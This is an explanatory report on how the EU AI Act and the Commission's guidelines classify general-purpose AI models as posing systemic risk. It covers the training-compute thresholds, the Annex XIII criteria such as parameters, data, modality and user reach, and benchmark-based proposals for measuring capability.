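# Non-compute criteria for designating general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk

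## How does an AI model come to be classed as posing systemic risk in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Part of it regulates AI systems, finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and classifies them by purpose. Chapter V regulates the general-purpose AI models on which companies build such products. Every provider of such a model (the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market) has certain duties, and providers of the most advanced models have more. The Act calls these most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce Chapter V and does so through its AI Office.

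Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares an AI system with a risky use to a supersonic aircraft, and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that an engineer could fit to civilian or military craft. The comparison helps explain why models have their own rules, since the engine's dangers exist before anyone has decided what to build around it.

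### General-purpose models and training compute

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The definition applies whether the provider offers the model as a download or sells access to it online. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

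A model must first qualify as general-purpose, because the stricter tier for systemic risk covers only general-purpose models. It excludes narrow models, however much harm they could do and however much computing power went into them.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model includes no unit of measurement, but the European Commission supplied one, training compute, in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says it chose training compute because it could not draw up a precise list of tasks that such a model must perform. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Training compute usually rises in proportion to the number of parameters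 multiplied by the number of training examples, so it combines both in one figure, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission still calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Under its indicative test, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from a text prompt. Computer code counts as text. Language gets priority because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission sees no other kind of output that brings so wide a range of abilities. Developers use roughly 10^23 FLOP to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, which a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) gives as a sign of generality.

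The Commission's consultation draft proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised this tenfold after concluding that several of its smaller reference models came from universities and research non-profits and did not represent the models the law should cover. Many models still exceed the higher threshold. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 possibly above it.

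A model can meet the test and still not count as general-purpose. Most of the Commission's examples of excluded models have a training compute of 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. One of them only transcribes speech. It meets the test because it produces text, but the Commission would exclude it because it does one narrow job. The same reasoning excludes models that only read text aloud, make music from prompts, sharpen images or fill in their damaged parts. Models for chess, video games, weather patterns or physical systems fail the test itself, since they generate neither language nor pictures from text. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose, and so covered by Chapter V, if it unusually shows significant generality and can handle a wide range of tasks competently.

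The Commission adds that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". Its guidelines set out the interpretation of the Act on which it will base its enforcement, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

No revision had appeared by late July 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines under the Act up to 20 July 2026, and its only entry for general-purpose models is still that of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but these dates look like mistakes because it describes the same 10^23 test under both. The Commission has left open the option of using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for this purpose later.

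### What counts as systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach (how many businesses and people use them, directly or through other products) or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to such things as public health, public security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model's provider through the companies that build on it to their customers.

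Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". This standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to change as capabilities grow, so a model that matched the most advanced models of 2024 may fall well short of those of 2026. The definition does not mention danger. A model that matches the most advanced models has high-impact capabilities whether or not it can help someone attack a power grid, and a model that lags in general but excels at one harmful task fits the definition poorly.

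It is less clear whether reach alone is enough. According to the European Commission's online text of Recital 111, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". On that wording, a mediocre model with a very large user base could qualify. Article 3(65) suggests otherwise, since it ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission relies on that tie in its guidelines, under which a provider who disproves the capabilities has also disproved the risk. The power of designation, described below, gives some support to the recital's wording, because it covers models with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. No court has yet resolved the difference.

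### The routes into the tier

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In practice there are three routes, because the Act also treats training compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities.

The direct route is Article 51(1)(a), which places a model in the tier when suitable technical tools and methods, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Taken literally, this would cover any model that performs as well as the leading ones, whatever its training compute. But the Act does not specify which tools to use or what score is enough. The Commission can specify these through delegated acts, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law, but it had adopted none on this point when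 it issued the guidelines. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February 2026 in which a review of the compute threshold was among the priorities and systemic-risk criteria were among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised".

Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that it will. This wording covers the whole condition, not just the compute threshold. In its guidelines, however, the Commission states that until a delegated act changes this, only crossing the compute threshold or making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities triggers the duty to notify. A model that matches the most advanced models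 with less compute may therefore be legally classed as posing systemic risk even though, on the Commission's reading, its provider has no duty to notify.

The compute presumption in Article 51(2) is the main route to classification for now. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities "pursuant to paragraph 1, point (a)". Exceeding the threshold is therefore evidence that the model meets the capability condition in that point, not a separate condition, and a provider can contest it. Falling below the threshold does not show that a model lacks such capabilities. The threshold is a hundred times higher than the indicative one for general-purpose models. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Besides the main training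 run, Recital 111 counts the computation that a provider uses to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model before deployment, where these serve to improve the model's capabilities.

Providers plan their computing resources before training, so they can usually predict whether a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. If it does not, they should keep monitoring compute use throughout the model's life.

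A provider contesting the presumption sends its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and the tools it will use. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Safety mitigations do not help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing systemic risks that the model still poses. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the arguments, the model is no longer classed as posing systemic risk, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate the model later.

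The 10^25 threshold is disputed. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms. By April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Raising it would increase reliance on the other routes, because a capable model between the old and new thresholds could be classed as posing systemic risk only through tests that the Commission has yet to specify, or by designation.

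Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size and number of users. The model does not have to reach a compute threshold. Designation takes effect when the provider learns of the decision, whereas a model that meets the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a) is classed as posing systemic risk as soon as it does so, whether or not its provider has told the Commission.

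### Duties, dates and enforcement

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence can escape the documentation duties on certain conditions, but they lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Membership of the tier adds the following:

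- notification of the model to the Commission;
- evaluations of the model, and assessment and mitigation of the systemic risks it poses;
- reports of serious incidents;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it.

Providers' work on risk continues throughout the model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run, well before release. Providers can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers that have not signed the code must report how they intend to comply by other means.

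These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026 and were not delayed by the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms the 2025 start of Chapter V and the 2026 start of the power to fine. The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

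The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to the Mondaq article, one set concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and post-release monitoring of models, and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

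Such requests matter because the Commission depends heavily on what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter from three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They point out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. The problem affects which models enter the tier as well as how providers act once their models are in it, since the compute presumption starts from the provider's own estimate.

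### Why the Act pairs a number with a discretionary power

Recital 111 contains most of the reasoning. Legislators regarded training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and accepted that people may understand a model's capabilities only after its release. But a compute threshold is practical because providers can check it before training begins. Some models will be more capable or influential than their compute suggests, so the legislators let the Commission designate models individually, based on an overall assessment of factors such as training data, users, modalities, autonomy and access to tools.

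## What do size, data, modality and user numbers tell a regulator?

Before the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, it must take into account seven criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. They cover the model's size and training (points a to c), the kinds of input and output it handles (d), its tested abilities (e) and its users (f and g). The Annex suggests measuring data in tokens (words or fragments of words).

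| Point | What it measures | Unit | Cut-off in the law | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | A count, usually in billions | None | The provider, and anyone who downloads the model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Tokens for size, no unit for quality | None | The provider |
| (c) | Computation used for training | FLOP, or a combination of estimates such as cost, time and energy | None in Annex XIII, but Article 51(2) sets the compute presumption at 10^25 FLOP | The provider |
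| (d) | Types of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences | A category, such as text to image | Mentions thresholds for each modality but does not set them | The provider, and to a large extent anyone who uses the model |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Test scores and descriptions | None | The provider and outside testers |
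| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach | Registered business users established in the EU | 10,000, which creates a presumption of high impact | The provider for its own customers, other companies for theirs |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | A count of users | None | Whichever company runs the service they signed up to |

Annex XIII gives the criteria no weights and does not state how many of them a model must meet. Recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission could therefore designate a model that ranks low on six criteria and very high on the seventh, provided it can show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. This also means a provider cannot calculate from its own figures whether its model will be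 designated.

Providers hold most of the technical figures. Annex XI of the Act requires them to document a model's parameters, modalities, training data, compute, training time and energy use, and the AI Office can ask for this documentation. Neither Annex XI nor Annex XII, which lists what providers must tell companies that build on their models, covers user numbers. Some free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties, so there may be no file on their data or compute when the Commission is deciding whether to designate them.

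### Parameters

The number of parameters is the easiest of the figures to check. The provider knows it, and anyone who downloads the model can count the parameters. Larger models tend to be more capable because they can store more of what is in their training data, but only if their developers train them on enough data.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list eight unnamed models with 0.6 billion to 3.8 billion parameters to illustrate how much compute such models take. The largest took the least training compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as the largest. The Commission published no test scores for the models, so the list does not show whether parameter count or compute is the better guide to their abilities.

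Parameter counts are harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given token. Annex XIII refers to "the number of parameters" without specifying which count to use.

The difference can be large enough to change a model's legal position. For some dense language models, in which every token passes through all the parameters, the Commission approximates training compute as

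C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that one token requires, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take an invented mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 50 billion are active, and 20 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. With the total, it gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the threshold. The lower figure is much closer to the calculations actually performed, since inactive experts do little work on a token.

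Neither total nor active parameter count is clearly better for judging a model's capability. The total is a rough guide to how much the model can store, and the active count is a rough guide to how much calculation it applies to each token. A regulator comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model will usually overrate the mixture-of-experts model if it uses total parameters, and may underrate it if it uses active parameters.

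### Size and quality of the training data

The size of the data set is close to the D in the compute formula, but D includes repeated passes over the same data. A developer that trains three times on a data set of 10 trillion tokens has processed 30 trillion tokens, and the compute figure reflects the 30 trillion. Size can also mislead when a data set contains many near-identical web pages, which add tokens without adding much for the model to learn.

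Data quality is more informative because it can raise a model's abilities without raising any of the figures for size. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger "parent" model. The Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the parent. It does generally count the compute used to generate synthetic data (data produced by a model), including data the developer discards. This rule does not cover publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

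A small model trained on a public collection of a leading model's answers could have modest parameter, token and compute figures and still have gained some of the leading model's skill. Of the criteria in points (a) to (c), only data quality could reveal this to the Commission.

Annex XIII provides no measure of data quality. The documentation under Annex XI would help somewhat, since it covers the data's type and origin and how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it. But two experts could read the same description and disagree about how much the data contributed. A provider also has little reason to emphasise that its data came from a stronger model if this makes designation more likely.

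### Compute and its stand-ins

Point (c) uses the same measure as the compute presumption, training compute, but sets no threshold. It also lets the Commission infer compute from "a combination of other variables", such as estimated training cost, time and energy use. This could help when a provider has not supplied a FLOP figure or the Commission doubts the one it has.

How well the stand-ins work depends on the hardware. The Commission's second method of estimating compute uses the formula

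C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the length of training in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed in use. One of the eight models in the guidelines, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

Training time gives only L. A month-long run could use a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Cost and energy are more informative, because dividing cost by the price of a chip-hour, or energy by the energy a chip uses in an hour, gives the number of chip-hours, N × L. But the Commission would still need to know how fast the chips were. If the developer of the image generator had used chips four times as fast for the same 200,000 hours, it would have performed four times as many calculations, possibly at a similar hourly price.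 The same cost therefore corresponds to more compute with each generation of hardware.

Cost has other weaknesses. A company that owns its chips may report a different figure from one that rents them, and a project's budget may include salaries and failed experiments. The Commission excludes failed experiments from training compute if the developer discards the results. Providers also do not have to document cost under Annex XI.

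Energy use is on that list, but a provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources. That estimate cannot serve as an independent check on compute, because it comes from the same data. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document had de-prioritised the Commission's work on a common method for estimating energy consumption.

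The FLOP figure is approximate. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and still have followed the guidelines. The Commission counts every operation equally, however many digits of precision the chip used. A study of compute thresholds in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* notes that complex architectures make compute harder to estimate, and discusses the problem of verifying declared and undeclared training runs.

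*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) states that only one of the Annex XIII criteria is connected to compute. That is true of the wording, since only point (c) mentions compute, but in practice points (a) and (b) are connected to it too. For a dense model, anyone who knows two of the three quantities (parameters, training tokens and compute) can calculate the third with the Commission's formula. High figures on points (a), (b) and (c) are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and so are low ones. A model that is more capable than its compute suggests will usually look unremarkable on all three points, apart from the quality of its data.

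### Modality

Modality is not part of the compute calculation, so point (d) can provide information that the FLOP figure does not. Modality mainly indicates how broad a model's capabilities are, which is why the Commission gives language priority in its test for general-purpose models. The Commission regards models that generate images or video as typically narrower.

Modality is a poor guide to a model's capabilities. A model that accepts text, images and sound may be worse at all three than several specialised models, and a text-only model can write the code for a drawing or operate other software. Modality labels can also be unclear. DNA and protein sequences are strings of letters, so a model that its provider describes as "text to text" may be able to write them.

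Point (d) also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". This implies that the Commission should compare an image model with other image models. That could matter because the best image generator might use far less compute than the leading language models and never reach 10^25 FLOP. But the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced general-purpose models without separating them by modality, and the Act gives no figures for individual modalities. Until the Commission sets some, it must decide case by case which models to compare and how close to the best a model has to be.

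The mention of biological sequences is more specific than anything else in the annex. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) takes it as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind, and uses it to argue for designating a protein model trained on about 10^24 FLOP. But working with biological sequences is a description that applies equally to a model that can help design a dangerous protein and one that can only sort harmless proteins into families.

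### Business users and end-users

Point (f) concerns whether a model's reach, rather than how it was built, gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission must presume that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model.

This presumption has much less effect than the one for compute. Reaching 10,000 business users does not place a model in the systemic-risk tier or oblige its provider to notify the Commission. It settles only one of the seven criteria that the Commission would consider if it chose to assess the model.

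Annex XIII counts the registered business users to whom a model has been made available, so a company that registered and never used the model counts as much as one that sends it a million requests a day. The annex does not define "registered business user" or make clear whether a company counts if it gets the model from a cloud platform and has no contract with the provider.

Point (g), the number of registered end-users, has no cut-off, no time limit and no restriction to the EU. On a literal reading, it includes people who opened an account years ago and never returned, and people outside the EU. It excludes anyone who uses a chatbot without logging in.

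### The Joint Research Centre's study of reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) gives the Commission expert advice on how to measure reach more precisely. It is one of six studies on general-purpose models produced by a pool of external experts, which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran between September 2024 and June 2025. The studies give the experts' views and do not bind the Commission.

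Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it inputs to which it responds. This includes people who type into a chatbot or upload documents for analysis. Indirect exposure includes reading an article without knowing that a model wrote it, receiving an automated decision, or seeing posts that a model selected. They exclude it because counting it would put every internet user within reach of every major model, making the measure useless for regulation.

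They propose three monthly counts for each model:

- registered users who send it more than a set number of requests through a website or app;
- unique internet addresses that do so without registering;
- users who do so through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which other software sends requests to a model.

The minimum number of requests should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. For API access, the experts prefer counting users to counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because keys are not tied to particular models and one user may have many. They also reject counting requests, since one user may send many.

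In the experts' view, downloads, search volume, news coverage and social media mentions cannot show how many people in the EU used a particular model in a particular month. Surveys cannot either, because people usually know they are using ChatGPT but not which version of which model answers them. The experts therefore conclude that the figures must come from the companies that run the services.

Their proposal would require anyone who makes a model accessible to report, whether or not they developed it. They call these companies "providers", but that term is narrower in the AI Act, so this report uses "hosts". Each host above a reporting threshold would send the enforcement authority a monthly file with one line per model, and the authority would add up each model's user numbers across hosts. The experts expect the threshold to be in the thousands of users across all of a host's general-purpose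 models, which would cover hundreds of hosts. Reach would become relevant to a model's systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either number, because almost no public data exists on how many people in the EU use each model.

Companies already produce similar figures for other EU laws. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* gives OpenAI's figure of about 159.1 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT search, in connection with ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But that figure is for a service, which may run on several models and switch between them.

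Model updates also complicate the proposed count. Röttger and colleagues would count users of a specific version, such as the GPT-4o release of 6 August 2024, whereas the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If a provider released a new version every two months, a count by version might never reach the millions, while a count under the Commission's definition would include users of every version.

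Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Act permits such reporting. Many hosts are not providers of the models they offer, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models may not apply to them. The documentation the Act requires from providers does not cover user numbers.

### Which users each count misses

An invented example shows how much user counts can differ. A company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, sells access through an API and publishes the weights for download. It has no chatbot of its own. All the users are in the EU, no one belongs to two groups, and everyone uses the model often enough to be counted.

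| How people use the model | People | What the provider's records show | What monthly reports would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of 3,700 firms that use the API internally | 74,000 | 3,700 business accounts | 3,700 API users |
| Customers of 300 firms whose products run on the API | 5 million | 300 business accounts | 300 API users, plus the customers of each firm above the reporting threshold |
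| Staff of 7,000 firms that buy access from a cloud platform running the downloaded weights | 140,000 | Nothing | 7,000 API users |
| Staff of 2,000 firms that run the weights on their own servers | 100,000 | Nothing | Nothing, because each firm has only about 50 users |
| Individuals who run the weights on their own computers | 50,000 | Nothing | Nothing, because the method excludes private use |

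The provider's records show 4,000 registered business users for the model, fewer than the 10,000 needed for the presumption in point (f) to apply. If the cloud platform's customers also count, the total is 11,000 and the presumption applies. Including the firms that run the weights themselves brings it to 13,000, although those firms may not have registered with anyone. The provider could be unaware that its model had passed 10,000, and a provider that wanted to stay below the threshold could leave more of the hosting to others.

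The provider has no registered end-users, because the 5 million people signed up with the 300 firms. Röttger and colleagues quote the third draft of the Code of Practice, which counted people who use products containing the model as end-users. That draft covered how providers assess risk, so it only suggests how the Commission might read point (g).

The monthly reports would count far more of the users than the provider's records would. If all 300 product firms reported, the total would be about 5.01 million of the 5.36 million people, which supports the experts' decision to leave out private use. Their method would count some people twice, such as those who use the same model through two services. The experts expect this effect to be negligible but give no figures to support that.

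The result would be very different for a model that people mainly download. Without the API customers, the example model would still have 290,000 users, but the reports would show 7,000. Those 290,000 are too few to matter on the experts' scale of millions. But they include the people the provider has least control over, since it cannot close their accounts or see what they ask.

None of these counts includes people who are affected by the model but don't use it. For example, an insurer that uses the model to sort a million claims overnight would count as one API user.

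### Is wide use a risk in itself?

Röttger and colleagues think that wide use of a chat assistant can itself pose a systemic risk, mainly because of bias. Chat assistants influence what information people receive and how it is presented. The effect on one person may be slight, but across millions of people it could add up to an effect on society. For instance, a model that tends to argue against AI regulation could sway public opinion, and one that falls back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories could reinforce them. Röttger and colleagues also mention models that favour US cultural norms and models that give misleading answers about climate change. A model need not be among the most advanced to do any of this. Because the harm comes from ordinary use, measures against deliberate misuse would not be enough to prevent it.

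The experts write that these risks are "almost certainly materialising right now", reasoning that many people already use such models and that any reasonably capable language model can be biased. Both reasons are plausible, but the study does not measure any change in users' opinions, so it does not show how large the effect is. The definition of reach also leaves out people the argument may cover. Someone who reads a slanted article that a model wrote may absorb the same bias as someone who asked the model directly, but only the person who asked would count. The experts leave out readers because there would be too many to count, which is a good practical reason but does not show that the effect on them is small.

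The opposing view is that a model few people use may be the more dangerous one. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, and that a sufficiently capable model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon. A single user could be enough to cause that kind of harm. A developer that knew its model had such abilities might restrict it to a few vetted customers, in which case the low user count would be a result of the danger, not evidence against it.

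Where people use a model also matters. A model with fifty customers, all of them hospitals or electricity grid operators, would score low on points (f) and (g), even though its failure could affect millions. Röttger and colleagues mention this kind of reach but exclude it from their study, and Annex XIII has no criterion for it.

These objections are stronger against using low reach as a reason to leave a model out of the tier than against using high reach as a reason to look more closely. Recital 110 of the Act treats systemic risk as increasing with both capabilities and reach, which makes sense for misuse as well as bias. If two models are equally able to help an attacker and equally easy to obtain, the one with more users is likely to have more attackers among them.

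Designating a mediocre model because of its reach alone is harder to justify, since the Act does not make clear whether reach can be enough. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that a model must have high-impact capabilities and also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. On that reading, wide use helps show that a capable model poses a systemic risk but cannot make up for a lack of capability. The Commission could answer that points (f) and (g) would have little purpose if user numbers could never be decisive.

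Even if the Commission won that argument, the resulting duties might not reduce the harm. The third draft of the Code of Practice, which Röttger and colleagues examined, singled out four types of systemic risk, all linked to advanced capabilities. It put discrimination and risks to democratic processes on a secondary list that providers could consider. Some duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would do little about a widely used model's political bias. Others are general enough to help. For example, a provider could include tests for bias in the report it must write on each model's risks. The experts do not recommend for or against bringing models into the tier based on their reach, but they warn that doing so would impose costs on more providers and could strain the regulator, which would need expertise in social harms as well as dangerous capabilities.

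## Can tests of capability and autonomy show which models belong in the tier?

Size, data and user numbers are indirect evidence of what a model can do. Point (e) of Annex XIII lets the Commission assess ability directly, through benchmarks and other evaluations. It directs the Commission to consider how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new, distinct tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to.

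According to Recital 111 in the European Commission's online text, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk associated with it. This is a demanding standard, because a test can predict one of these well and another badly. An exam-style benchmark, for instance, might rank models accurately by general ability but predict risk poorly.

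### The considerations in point (e)

People can use a general-purpose model for a task its developer never trained it on by describing the task in a prompt. Counting such tasks is difficult because the total depends on how the work is divided. Translation between ten languages could be one task or ninety, one for each pair in each direction. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring a few broad cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning.

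Adaptability is how easily a model learns something new, from a few examples in a prompt or from further training. It matters most for models that people can download and retrain, because their abilities may change after release. The Act does not define scalability, which could mean how much a model improves with more computing power per task, or how many copies of it someone can run at once.

The company that builds a product on a model usually decides which tools to connect, and that company is often not the model's provider. Burden and colleagues point out that web search or a calculator lets a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail, and that a language model with no interface is just an "inert matrix". An evaluator therefore has to choose a set of tools before testing, and the result describes the model with those tools.

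Of these considerations, autonomy has the best-known measure, the time horizon developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code). METR gives agents tasks that take skilled people anything from seconds to many hours, then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) cites METR's finding that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

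In an official but undated answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk states that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models on which agents run. The Act has no separate category for agents, so this is the main way a model's suitability for agents could bring it into the systemic-risk tier. The Service Desk calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary and does not say what level of autonomy would be enough. "Decisive" could also mean only that autonomy tips the balance when other criteria already point towards designation.

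### Turning benchmark scores into one number

The most detailed proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities is another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine several benchmark results into one score and compare it with a reference model's score. They argue that this is more robust than using compute or model size because benchmark results, unlike FLOP, reflect the quality of the training data. They leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

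The first step is to choose the benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, measure general ability or add a skill the others miss, and still leave room for the best models to improve. It should also be cheap to run, which the experts suggest might mean under $1,000 and under three days of one skilled person's time. They propose six:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects with ten possible answers each;
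- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, short programming exercises;
- a subset of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes faults in real software;
- a subset of MLE-bench, in which an agent does machine-learning engineering.

The next step is to test many models on all the benchmarks and put the results in a table. The experts did this for 33 models, but used only the first four benchmarks. Those four include no agent tests, so the worked example does not measure autonomy.

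They then use principal components analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising measurements that tend to rise and fall together. Each model can be thought of as a point on a graph with four axes, one for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the experts interpret a model's position along it as its general capability. The formula is

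Score = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average result of all the models on that benchmark, sᵢ measures how widely their results vary, and pᵢ is the benchmark's weight in the first component. A score of zero corresponds to the average model in the table. The averages, spreads and weights stay fixed until someone updates the table, so they can be combined into one multiplier for each benchmark and one constant. With results written as fractions between 0 and 1, this gives

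Score = 2.60A + 3.27B + 2.30C + 1.98D − 5.25

where A is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, B on GPQA-diamond, C on MATH-level-5 and D on HumanEval.

The multipliers differ mainly because results vary more on some benchmarks than on others. After adjusting for that, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26%.

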